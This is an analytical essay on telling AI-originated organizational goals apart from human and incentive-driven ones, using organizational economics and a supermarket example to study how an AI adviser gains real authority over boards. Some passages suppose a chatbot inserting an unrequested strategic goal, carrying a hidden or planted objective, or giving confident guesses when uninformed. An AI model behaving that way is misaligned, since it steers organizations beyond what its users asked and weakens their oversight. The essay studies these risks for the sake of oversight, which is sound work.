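# Telling AI-originated goals apart from human goals in AI-assisted organizations

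## What is an organization's goal, and where can it come from?

Organizations have goals, or at least people talk as if they do. A hospital might aim to treat everyone in its district, and a retailer might aim to have the lowest prices in town. People who ask where such a goal came from usually look at the organization's leaders and at the targets, pay schemes and rules they work under. But companies and public bodies increasingly plan with the help of AI models (programs such as chatbots that answer questions, compare options and draft documents), so a goal may also become part of a strategy because an AI recommended it. Attributing a goal means working out which of these sources it came from, or how much each contributed.

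Suppose a supermarket chain has sold cheap food for forty years. Its executives spend a few months planning with a chatbot, and the board then votes to give up low prices and build a premium range. The vote is recorded in the minutes, but it is much harder to say whose idea the change was. Part of the difficulty is older than AI, because it is not obvious what it means for a supermarket chain, as opposed to a person, to have a goal.

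### Announced goals and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) that an organization's public statements are a poor guide to its goals. Official goals, the ones in charters and annual reports, are "purposely vague and general", he wrote. They don't specify how the organization will pursue them or which takes priority when two conflict. Perrow looked in operating policies for operative goals, the aims that an organization's spending and conduct actually serve. He argued that the most pressing task at each stage of an organization's growth, such as raising capital or coordinating its specialists, shapes these goals because the people who can perform that task gain power over them. In his main example, voluntary hospitals, a hospital that needs a new building depends on the trustees who can raise the money, while one whose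 main work is difficult surgery depends on its doctors.

Kerr (1995) applied the distinction to politics in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is an official goal that nobody objects to. The operative version has to specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go without it, so most candidates don't state it until after the election. The supermarket chain could likewise keep the slogan "good food for every family" throughout its change of strategy. An auditor could date the change more reliably from shelf plans, supplier contracts and price lists, because those are where the chain had to give something up.

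### Constraints and bargains

Linder and Foss (2018), in *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, describe a basic objection to the idea of organizational goals, which is that only individuals can truly have goals, so an organization's goal is at best shorthand for something complicated that many people do together. They credit the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon with one answer. Simon proposed in 1964 that an organizational goal consists of constraints on the decisions people make in their roles. For example, a buyer at a cheap supermarket chain must find a pasta sauce that costs less than a certain amount, keeps for a year and comes from a supplier who can fill every store. She need not care whether poor families eat well, and may have taken the job because it was quiet and near home. Her motives explain why she works there, but only indirectly what she buys. On this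 view, the chain's goal changes when its constraints change, such as when a minimum grade of tomato replaces the cost ceiling. An auditor can therefore look for who proposed each new constraint, though a list of constraints will not show why anyone wanted them.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They described the firm as a coalition whose members want different things. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, explains how such a coalition arrives at a goal. The members bargain and offer one another something in return for support, often promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise wins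 votes and also determines what the school will try to do. A goal set this way can last for years even if it is nobody's first choice.

Cyert and March expected people in a coalition to slant the information they pass on, and the recipients to adjust for the slant. Directors know what a head of sales stands to gain from a rosy forecast, so they can adjust for it, but they may have no idea how a chatbot's output is slanted.

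*Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) sets out how the research tradition that grew out of this work explains when a new goal gets in. Managers compare a number, such as profit, with a level they consider good enough, based on past results and on rivals. When the number falls short, they look for something else to do, starting close to the problem and stopping at the first option that looks satisfactory. Well over 200 studies bear on this model, most of them about company profitability. Greve finds the total impressive but says that the model's psychological basis is unclear and that there is little evidence on whether individual employees behave this way. If the model is even roughly right, the order in which options appear matters a good deal, so a chatbot that supplies the first satisfactory option may end the search.

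### Can a group have a view of its own?

Some philosophers treat certain organizations as agents in their own right. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can act intentionally because it has a "corporate internal decision structure", consisting of a chart of offices and levels of authority and rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the corporation's. On his account, a director's private wish to sell better food becomes a corporate intention once the board adopts it by the proper procedure, for reasons that fit the company's policies. Critics replied that such charts seldom match how companies actually decide, and this objection is stronger when a chatbot, which appears on no chart, drafts the plan. By French's test, the premium range is the chain's own policy, whoever or whatever thought of it. The test therefore establishes whose goal it is but not where the goal came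 from. Similarly, one party can have the right to approve a decision (formal authority) while another effectively controls it (real authority).

There is also a logical obstacle to inferring a group's view from its members' views. Suppose the supermarket's board has three directors, who agree that the chain should go premium if, and only if, shoppers will pay more and the store refit will stay on budget. They vote as follows.

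| | Shoppers will pay more | The refit will stay on budget | Go premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board therefore has to pick a procedure. The chain stays cheap if the board votes on the conclusion, but goes premium, against the judgment of two of the three directors, if it votes on the conditions and then applies the rule. If there is a third condition, such as farms being able to supply enough good produce, and each director doubts a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one. A board that votes on the conditions then adopts a plan that all three directors would have voted down.

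According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the formal study of such cases grew out of a paradox that Kornhauser and Sager found in the law, where several judges may have to rule on one case. A board can end up with a goal that none of its members favored without any AI involvement, so for an auditor, the lack of a human supporter is weak evidence of a machine's influence. Whoever splits the question into conditions also has some influence over the answer, and that may be a chatbot drafting the board paper.

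Christian List and Philip Pettit drew on results of this kind in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes their view that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes such as beliefs and aims to groups as well as individuals, yet group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. In the example, the board's view comes entirely from the directors' votes on the conditions, but nobody could work it out from their opinions of the premium range alone. List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among the collectives that can pursue goals over and above their members.

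Not everyone accepts this. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and offers an alternative account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronize their intentions. Attribution doesn't require settling this question, because there are causes to trace whether the chain has a goal of its own or "the chain's goal" is shorthand for constraints and bargains among people. An auditor does have to take a side in a narrower dispute, because the answer determines what evidence to collect. Some who believe in group agents treat them as black boxes and infer their aims from outward behavior, whereas *Explaining collective agency* defends the view that an interpreter needs to know what the individual members have in mind.

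### Three sources

A human principal is a person or body entitled to set the organization's aims, such as an owner, a board or a minister. Suppose a new education minister wants every child to learn to swim, and her department starts paying for pools. The aim is hers in the sense that she held it before the department did, and the department adopted it on her instructions.

An institutional incentive is a reward, target, contract or rule that pushes an organization toward a choice regardless of who is in charge. Kerr describes an insurance company that tried to measure how accurately its clerks paid surgical claims by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. These counts missed many overpayments because customers who got too much, unlike those who got too little, often kept quiet. Writing to the doctor to ask which operation had been performed would have hurt the clerks' figures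 for speed. New clerks soon learned the saying "When in doubt, pay it out!" No executive needed to favor generosity for this to happen, and new executives using the same measures would probably have got the same result.

It is easy to overestimate how much incentives explain. Kerr also cites Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists were paid $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 (95%) led to a finding of incapacity. The fees could explain that rate, but so could people rarely taking competent relatives to court. We can't tell these explanations apart without figures from a place with flat fees.

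The remaining source is an AI's recommendation. According to Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). If directors who are split between two strategies adopt the one the AI recommends, the recommendation has settled the choice. But the resulting goal is AI-originated only if the AI's own leanings mainly explain its content, and here the directors wrote both options. If they also told the AI that their bonuses depend on margin, its recommendation may simply reflect that incentive.

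In the supermarket chain, all three sources are present and favor a premium range. The founder has wanted to sell better food for years, the managers' bonuses depend on profit margin (the share of each sale that remains after costs), and the chatbot recommended the range. Suppose a $1.00 jar of pasta sauce costs the chain 95 cents, a margin of 5%, and a $3.00 jar costs $2.40, a margin of 20%. If the chain goes from selling 10,000 cheap jars to selling 700 expensive ones, its profit on sauce falls from $500 to $420 while the margin quadruples. The new range can therefore raise the managers' bonuses while reducing the owners' profit.

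An auditor could start with the bonus contracts, the founder's old letters or the chat logs, and each would seem to explain the switch completely. Even without the chatbot, the founder and the managers might have pushed the range through. The sources are also connected, since somebody designed the bonus scheme, and executives who stood to gain from it typed the questions to the chatbot.

### AI in the boardroom in 2026

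It is uncertain how often an AI is in a position to supply a goal. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports on a survey by Board Intelligence of just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, the US, Scandinavia and the Middle East. The headline figure, that 98% of companies had discussed whether to involve AI in boardroom decisions, combines three groups. In 49% of cases the board was actively discussing which parts of the process to delegate to AI, in 34% it had discussed AI without formally proposing any specific change, and in 15% it had left the matter to management. Birchall describes the 49% as boards reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make, which sounds much more cautious. On either wording, the figures measure discussion, not how many strategies an AI shaped. Board Intelligence also sells AI software to boards, so it benefits from the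 impression that they are all moving towards buying it.

The evidence from individual cases is firmer. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 by giving an AI called SKAI a voting seat on its board. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

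Other reports of executive use are plausible, but they are anecdotes about customers from people with something to sell. The head of Diligent, which makes software for directors, told Birchall that some executives rehearse difficult discussions with digital replicas of their colleagues, and that one director has an AI argue against every acquisition. McEnteggart says AI is mostly used for routine work for now, summarizing board papers and tidying up minutes. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon". Even a summary can affect the choice of a goal, because a director who reads only the summary sees only the options it contains.

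Several parties would want to know where a goal came from. Shareholders in the supermarket chain would want to know whether the premium range serves them or the managers' bonuses. A regulator that vets directors needs to know whether those directors are the ones deciding; McEnteggart observes that nobody can vouch that a bot is fit and proper to sit on a board. A court may have to settle what a company intended, for which the law has its own tests. The board itself perhaps has the most practical use for the answer, because directors who misjudge the source will fix the wrong thing. If the founder's taste drove the switch, the other directors can argue with the founder. If the bonus scheme drove it, they can rewrite the scheme. If the chatbot drove it, they can put the question to a different model or decide without one.

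## When does a goal come from the AI rather than from the people who use it?

The simplest way to find out whether the chatbot gave the supermarket chain its new goal is to ask what the chain would have done without the chatbot. If the board would have kept low prices, the chatbot made a difference. We call this the removal test.

Too many things pass this test. Suppose the finance director thinks that refitting the stores will cost $60 million, then uses a pocket calculator and finds that the correct total is $40 million. The board approves the premium range at $40 million but would have rejected it at $60 million. Without the calculator the chain would have stayed cheap, yet nobody would say that the premium range was the calculator's idea. The calculator corrected a number, and the aim came from whoever proposed the range.

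The removal test can also miss a real source. Suppose the directors took the idea of a premium range straight from the chatbot's report, but the founder was going to propose one the following month anyway. The chain would have gone premium without the chatbot, so the test would not identify the chatbot as the source. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking about the actual meeting and the papers the directors had there, rather than about where the chain would have ended up eventually. The auditor also has to decide what "without the chatbot" means, because the answer could differ depending on whether the board would have hired a consultant, used a rival model or done nothing.

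### One cause among many

Philosophers call the general difficulty causal selection. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes it as deciding to emphasize some causes in an explanation and leave the rest in the background. When a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, people blame the cigarette, even though the fire needed oxygen just as much. John Stuart Mill thought science had no grounds for separating "the cause" from the other conditions in this way. The philosopher Kenneth Waters has suggested a basis for doing so, namely which causes actually vary across the cases being compared. Few forests contain a burning cigarette, but all contain oxygen, so oxygen is only a potential difference maker.

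For the supermarket, the answer depends on what we compare it with. If every chain in the country plans with the same chatbot and only this one went premium, the chatbot alone can't explain the difference, though the founder's taste might. But if we compare the chain with itself a year earlier, before it started using the chatbot, the chatbot is one of the things that changed. Both comparisons are legitimate, so an auditor should say which one the audit uses.

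The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that this does not make the answer a matter of taste. She holds that investigators choose what they want to control, and the facts then determine which cause gives them that control. *Causal selection in context* objects that the two steps are harder to separate, because what investigators want to explain depends partly on the causes their methods can already detect. An auditor who has a good search tool for chat logs, but no access to pay contracts, will likewise tend to ask questions that chat logs can answer. Still, the supermarket's board has a fairly definite purpose. It wants to know what it would have to change to get a different aim, and it could be right or wrong about that.

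### The dial and the switch

The philosopher James Woodward compared a radio's on/off switch, which determines whether a listener hears anything, with its tuning dial, which determines which station they hear. In *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, Ferreira Ruiz (2021) sets out the definition behind the comparison. A cause is specific to an effect when both have many possible states and each state of the cause mostly goes with its own state of the effect. Much of the debate about causal specificity concerns genetics. Changes to a DNA sequence alter in many specific ways the RNA that a cell copies from it, while changes to the enzyme that does the copying mostly slow or stop the process.

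The calculator is like the switch. It can make the premium plan look affordable or unaffordable, but a different brand of calculator would not have led the chain to open vegetarian canteens instead. This suggests a swap test, in which we replace the AI's leanings with different ones, keep everything the users told it the same, and see whether the content of the aim changes. The table shows how three imaginary models might respond to two requests.

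| Request | Model that favors premium goods | Model that favors expansion | Model that favors efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should the chain aim for?" | Better food at higher prices | A store in every town | The lowest costs in the industry |
| "How can we keep the lowest prices in town?" | Low prices, with a few luxury lines to pay for them | Low prices, through bulk buying for more stores | Low prices, through a smaller staff |

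Using a different model changes the goal if the executives ask it what to aim for, but only the means if they ask how to keep prices low.

An AI-originated goal is one whose content depends mainly on the AI's own leanings, rather than on what its users asked for or the incentives they described to it. To test this, an auditor would change the model while keeping the request the same, then change the request while keeping the model the same, and see which change affects the goal more. There are ways to quantify this, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

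It does inherit a weakness from specificity, which Ferreira Ruiz argues combines two separate things, repertoire (how many possibilities there are) and connectedness (how closely the possibilities on each side match up). A dial with 20 positions for 20 stations and a dial with four positions for four stations are equally well connected, but the first has a larger repertoire. If 12 of the 20 positions play the same Genesis program, the dial keeps its 20 positions but loses connectedness. An on/off switch has almost no repertoire and perfect connectedness, so it is unclear whether to call it very specific or hardly specific.

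The same problem arises for the split board that lets an AI choose between the directors' two strategies. The choice may depend entirely on the AI's leanings, but the AI has only two options. It seems best to keep "AI-originated" for cases where the AI's leanings could have led to a wider range of aims.

An auditor also has to decide which alternative chatbot leanings to consider. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths et al., 2015) shows that the specificity of a cause is well defined only once someone assigns a probability to each of its states. If the auditor includes a chatbot that would steer every company into an unrelated business, almost any goal will seem to depend on the choice of chatbot. It is reasonable to consider only models that the chain could realistically have used at the time.

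### Five versions of the supermarket

Suppose the founder tells the chatbot that the chain should sell better food and asks how to do it without closing any stores. The chatbot proposes a premium range, starting with bread and sauces in twelve stores. Without the chatbot, the chain might have improved its cheap products instead, so the removal test comes out positive. But a model with other leanings would have proposed another way to sell better food, such as fresh-food counters or contracts with local farms. In either case, the goal is the founder's and the AI supplies only the means.

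A means can become a goal, however. Suppose profits fall one year and the executives ask the chatbot how they can keep prices low. It suggests selling a few expensive sauces to subsidize the cheap staples. The sauces sell well, so the chain sets sales targets for them, hires buyers who know fine food and gives the range its best shelves. Four years later the staples cost as much as they do in other shops, and nobody remembers that the sauces were meant to subsidize them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of gradual change in priorities "goal shift". One of its examples is a research community that starts out wanting to publish good research and ends up wanting to publish as much as possible.

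This version is hard to classify. Without the chatbot there would have been no expensive sauces, and a different model might have suggested a loyalty card, which the chain might now be organized around instead. Both tests are therefore positive. Yet the chatbot never proposed giving up low prices. It supplied the content of the new aim, but that content became an aim because of the sales targets people set. An auditor who reported only one of these causes would mislead the board.

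In another version, the directors ask the chatbot for three strategies to discuss at their annual retreat. It offers a premium range, organic stores and a string of delicatessens. The directors argue for two days, have a consultant check the figures and choose the premium range. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at the marketing group Serviceplan, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that people in this position may stay in the approval loop "while quietly disappearing from the framing loop". Her article is an opinion piece with no data on how often this happens, but the distinction is real. Without the chatbot, the directors would have drawn up their own list, and a model with other leanings might have included an option that kept prices low. Since all three options gave up low prices, the directors chose only how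 the chain would go upmarket, after the AI had settled that it would. Whether the goal counts as AI-originated therefore depends on how precisely the auditor describes it.

Sometimes the goal behind an AI's advice comes from an institutional incentive that its users described in the prompt. The executives mention that managers' bonuses depend on profit margin, and the chatbot recommends the range with the highest margin. The board might not have acted without this advice, so the removal test again comes out positive. But most models would probably have recommended the same range, and if the prompt had said that bonuses depended on the number of shoppers, the advice might have been to cut prices.

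However, a model may favor high margins anyway. Chin and colleagues say that AI systems for management consulting are typically built around short-term measures such as revenue growth, cost reduction and market share. If so, a model might recommend an expensive range even to a company that pays flat salaries. The auditor would have to repeat the question without the sentence about bonuses (a replay) to learn whether that sentence made a difference.

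A goal most clearly comes from the AI when the executives asked for something else. For example, executives at a grocery chain ask a chatbot for a schedule for repainting the stores, and its plan begins by stating that the chain should become the country's leading premium grocer. The colors, signs and product displays all follow from that goal, and the board approves the whole plan. Without the chatbot, the chain would have repainted its stores and kept its prices the same, and a plan from a different model would have contained a different goal or none.

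Even then, somebody may have held an aim that nobody stated in the request. If the executives uploaded the founder's old letters along with the floor plans, the ambition may have come from the letters. Holding the request fixed therefore requires holding fixed every document, earlier conversation and standing instruction that the model received. The model may also have a hidden objective, which an auditor could look for only by testing the model itself.

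### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues place cases like these in a broader account of what it means to lose control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. On their account, an organization in control can set and change its goals. To achieve them, it also needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and departments and staff whose own goals fit the organization's.

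Control can fail when an organization sets its goals or when it pursues them. When Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts against company policy, it failed to carry out the airline's goals, which had not changed. Chin and colleagues give strategic roadmaps written by AI as an example of failure in goal-setting, and say organizations increasingly adopt these roadmaps as the "proximate source" of their stated objectives. They offer little evidence of an increase. Their main example is a firm that charges $900 an hour to help clients build and run AI analysts, which does not show that the clients take their goals from those analysts.

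The distinction matters to an auditor because ordinary performance figures mostly measure how well an organization pursues its goals. A chain that launches its premium range on time and within budget appears to be in control, wherever the goal came from. It may actually be in control even if the goal came from an AI, since Chin and colleagues accept that AI can help an organization by suggesting goals it would not have considered. On their account, control depends on whether the board can still set a different goal.

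They also acknowledge that goal-setting and decision-making overlap, because a decision at one level of an organization sets a goal for the level below. For a board that wants profit, the premium range is a means, but it becomes a goal for the buyer who has to fill the shelves. The auditor therefore has to specify whose goal is in question before running either test.

### Is any goal really the AI's own?

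Some people would object that the whole category is a mistake, since everything in an AI came from human beings. Their argument could go as follows:

1. An AI's leanings come entirely from its developers' decisions and the text they trained it on.
2. People made those decisions and wrote that text.
3. If an AI's leanings come from people, then any aim that results from those leanings originated with those people.
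4. Therefore, no aim originates with an AI.

The first two premises are close enough to true, although models now write some of the text that developers use for training. Neither premise implies that anyone intended the result. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that the makers of learning machines can't, in principle, predict what those machines will do. A leaning toward premium groceries may be something no developer or author intended.

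The third premise is the weak one, because it would also rule out most human goals. Suppose the head of buying proposes the premium range because she grew up in a family of cooks and her business school taught her to care about margins. Her parents and teachers gave her those leanings, but we still say the strategy came from her because she is its proximate origin, the nearest source that settled its content, though not its ultimate origin. An AI can be a proximate origin in the same sense.

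List similarly points out that parents help make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He is writing about responsibility and has fairly autonomous systems in mind, so the comparison only indirectly supports a claim about chatbots and goals. An adult can examine her upbringing and reject parts of it, whereas a chatbot's basic leanings generally stay the same until its developer changes the model. This difference seems important for blame but matters less for attribution, since tastes that the head of buying has never examined can still determine what the chain sells.

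The objection still has some force when a developer planted the leaning on purpose. If luxury food brands had paid the developer to make its model favor their products, "AI-originated" would describe the last step correctly but hide the party the board most needs to know about. A human equivalent would be a buyer who takes bribes from a supplier. An auditor who finds a strong leaning should therefore also ask whether anyone intended it.

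### Does the AI have to be an agent?

Perhaps only an agent can be the source of a goal, and a chatbot may not be an agent. According to List, an agent has states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and the capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List argues that some organizations and some AI systems do too. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI whose "hardware" is people rather than electronics. But he allows that some weaker systems are best seen as advanced tools.

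List also identifies a difference that is useful for attribution. People make up a group agent, but they only cause an AI system to exist and influence what it does. Two boards whose members have the same attitudes and follow the same procedures must reach the same view, but they could type the same words into two different chatbots and receive different strategies. List concedes that he has no formal proof that an AI's agency can't be reduced to people's, though such a proof exists for groups. He doesn't think he needs one, because there was never any reason to suppose that people's attitudes determine an AI's the way members' attitudes determine a group's.

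The removal and swap tests work whether or not the AI is an agent. A leaning is a regular tendency in a system's advice, and it can shape an aim even if the system has no desires. A spreadsheet that always lists the highest-margin option first could have a similar effect on a tired board.

Agency affects where an auditor should look. A system with only a tendency to favor premium goods will probably show it when somebody asks about strategy. A system that has the goal of taking the chain upmarket and can act on it might also pursue that goal while drafting job advertisements, ranking suppliers or summarizing a customer survey. The strategy papers would then contain only part of the evidence.

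## How can an AI steer an organization when people approve every decision?

The chatbot may have more say over the supermarket chain's aims than the directors choose to give it, even though they can reject any plan it drafts and it has no vote, budget or staff. Economists have long known that people without the right to decide often get their way, and much of their explanation carries over to AI advisers.

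In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal can't fully observe. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting, in 1932, that the owners of large corporations did not control them. Managers who control a company they don't own may enrich themselves at its expense, work too little, spend its money on perks or expand it for the sake of size. A chatbot has no use for perks, so some of these dangers disappear, but there is still a gap between what it tends to recommend and what the owners would choose if they knew everything relevant.

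### Four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. An AI could take part in each.

| Step | What it involves | What an AI might do at the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing a use of resources | Draft the plan for a premium range |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | Summarize the plan for the directors |
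| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposals | Pick suppliers and write the orders |
| Monitoring | Measuring performance and giving rewards | Write the quarterly report on the range |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". The owner of a corner shop can safely do all four, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes. But Fama and Jensen argue that when the people managing decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, organizations survive by giving decision control to somebody else. The executive who proposes a premium range shouldn't also approve it and judge whether it worked.

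A chatbot bears no financial consequences, so by this reasoning its proposals need independent control. The chain seems to have that control because only directors vote, but one model may have drafted the plan, summarized it for the board and later reported on the results. Fama and Jensen consider management and control separate when no individual has exclusive rights to both for the same decision. An AI has no rights, so the chain could meet this definition even if the same leanings influenced every step.

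Their theory also explains why people low in a large organization usually initiate proposals: they have the relevant knowledge, and it is hard to pass upward. A store manager in a poor district, for example, knows which customers put things back at the till. Executives, by contrast, ask a chatbot for proposals because drafts take almost no effort to produce, so initiation may move away from the people who know the most.

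### When it makes sense to approve without checking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how an adviser can gain real authority while the principal keeps all the formal authority. Suppose the principal is the supermarket's board, which can adopt one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that doing nothing is better than picking at random. The board studies the projects and learns what all of them are worth with probability E; otherwise it learns nothing. The adviser learns the same thing with probability e. If E is 0.3 and e is 0.9, there are three possible outcomes.

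| Who is informed | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The board, with or without the adviser | 0.30 | The board adopts its own favorite |
| Only the adviser | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | The board approves the adviser's favorite |
| Nobody | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | The board does nothing |

The adviser's real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, or 0.63. The board approves a project in 93 cases out of 100, and the adviser has made the choice in 63 of those, though the minutes would look the same in all 93.

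The board may still like many of the adviser's choices in these 63 cases. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of its best possible profit that the board can expect from the adviser's favorite project. In a simple version of the model, α is also the probability that the board and the adviser have the same favorite. If α is 0.8, the adviser's choice differs from an informed board's in only about 13 cases out of 100 (0.63 × 0.2). Without the adviser, though, the board would have done nothing in all 63. The removal test therefore gives a much higher measure of the adviser's influence than a comparison with a well-informed board does.

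The model also shows why a board might stop checking. Let B be the profit from the board's favorite project and g(E) the cost of the attention needed to reach a given E. The board's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

An uninformed board can expect αeB by approving whatever the adviser suggests. Becoming informed raises this to B, so the return on extra attention is proportional to 1 − αe. The board therefore gains less from reading the plan when the adviser is better. With α at 0.8, for example, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers 1 − αe from 0.6 to 0.28.

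The two effects compound. Suppose, for simplicity, that the burden of attention rises in such a way that the board's best choice of E is 1 − αe. When e is 0.5, the board sets E at 0.6 and the adviser's real authority is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When e is 0.9, the board sets E at 0.28 and the adviser's real authority is 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The adviser is less than twice as well informed in the second case but has more than three times the real authority. The board is also better off, because its payoff after subtracting the burden of attention rises from 0.58B to 0.76B. Directors who approve a plan without much study may be using their time sensibly, so urging them to be more diligent may not achieve much.

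Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. They observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Aghion and Tirole model a human adviser who works harder when he expects to get his way. A principal who checks everything discourages him and may receive fewer good ideas, so the principal can do better by leaving him alone. A chatbot drafts the next plan just as readily after the board has rejected the last ten. This removes one of the main reasons for a principal to hold back, so boards should, if anything, interfere more with an AI's proposals than with a talented executive's.

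An uninformed adviser in the model also admits that he doesn't know, because if he guessed, the board might approve a project that hurts him. A chatbot may produce a confident plan even when it is uninformed. If it always does, and the board always approves when it is uninformed itself, the board adopts the chatbot's plan in 70 cases out of 100 instead of 63, and the plans in the additional seven cases are guesses.

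A more serious problem is that the model assumes both parties know α, whereas directors may not know how a chatbot's advice is slanted. Suppose that e is 0.9 and the board believes α is 0.95 when it is really 0.5. The board then thinks the return on attention is proportional to 0.145, while the true figure is 0.55. It will check far too little, and the approved plans may not reveal the mistake.

The model also assumes that the board does its own research. Directors who learn about the premium range by questioning the chatbot that proposed it may feel informed without being able to reach a different conclusion, in which case their E is effectively lower than they think.

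Formal authority can still help a board that knows very little. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled out the harmful projects. This works only if the principal can verify the evidence. For example, the supermarket's board could demand signed quotes for the refit, but a chatbot's assurance that shoppers will love the new sauces would not be enough.

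### A private adviser for the chief executive

Boards usually get the AI's advice through the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models what happens when the chief executive can consult an AI privately and almost for free, as the head of the games company Krafton did over a disputed payout.

In their model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has to assess it. If she can't do so alone, she can ask the board for help, but asking makes her look less able and makes the board more likely to replace her. Shareholders who want her to ask anyway choose a somewhat friendly board, one that may keep her even when a better candidate is available. An AI gives her another source of help. The model assumes that without AI she fails to assess 50 of every 100 deals she finds. If an AI can assess 40% of those, only 30 are left that neither of them can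 assess.

Shareholders respond by making the board even friendlier to the chief executive, so that she will talk to it again. She becomes harder to dismiss, but they pay her less, so she ends up no better off. In an article for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Ferreira gives the example of an acquisition. A chief executive with AI-generated scenarios may see less reason to involve directors early, so the board contributes less and sees less of how she reaches the decision. Directors can use AI too, but Ferreira and Li find that this reverses the effect only if AI improves the directors' abilities considerably more than the chief executive's.

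This model is theoretical and uses no data on actual boards. Its AI has no leanings; it either solves a problem or doesn't. The model therefore can't show that AI changes a company's aims, but it gives a reason to expect E to fall just as e rises. Ferreira and Li also cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". Their answers were right less often, and they became more confident. If chief executives react the same way, they will keep some problems from the board that neither they nor the AI has solved.

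### How carefully do managers check an AI's work?

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on managers in human resources and finance. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, 23% of whom worked in organizations that already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, 813 managers provided usable data in an experiment that gave them 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to be told that the otherwise identical drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

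Labeling the drafts as the work of an AI employee rather than a tool made no detectable difference on average, but it did among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts. When these managers thought an AI employee had written the drafts, their accuracy score was about 0.07 lower than the 0.44 scored by those who thought they were checking a tool's output. The score combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about eight points more to the AI. They were 22 points more likely to request an additional review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

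The results are preliminary, and the subgroup is small. If it made up 23% of those who finished the experiment, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The researchers also didn't decide which companies put AI on their charts, although they found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI didn't produce the same pattern. The errors were in routine documents, and such errors are easier to define than a questionable aim in a strategy. The study is therefore modest evidence that the way a company describes an AI can weaken ratification. The average manager checked the AI employee's drafts about as well as the tool's, so the study doesn't support the stronger claim that managers generally approve an AI's work without careful checking.

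### Giving the AI a vote

A few organizations have also given an AI formal authority. The best-known current example is SKAI, which has a voting seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board that analyzes regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It can vote on strategic and financial matters, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). The announced agenda for its first meeting, on October 17, 2025, covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

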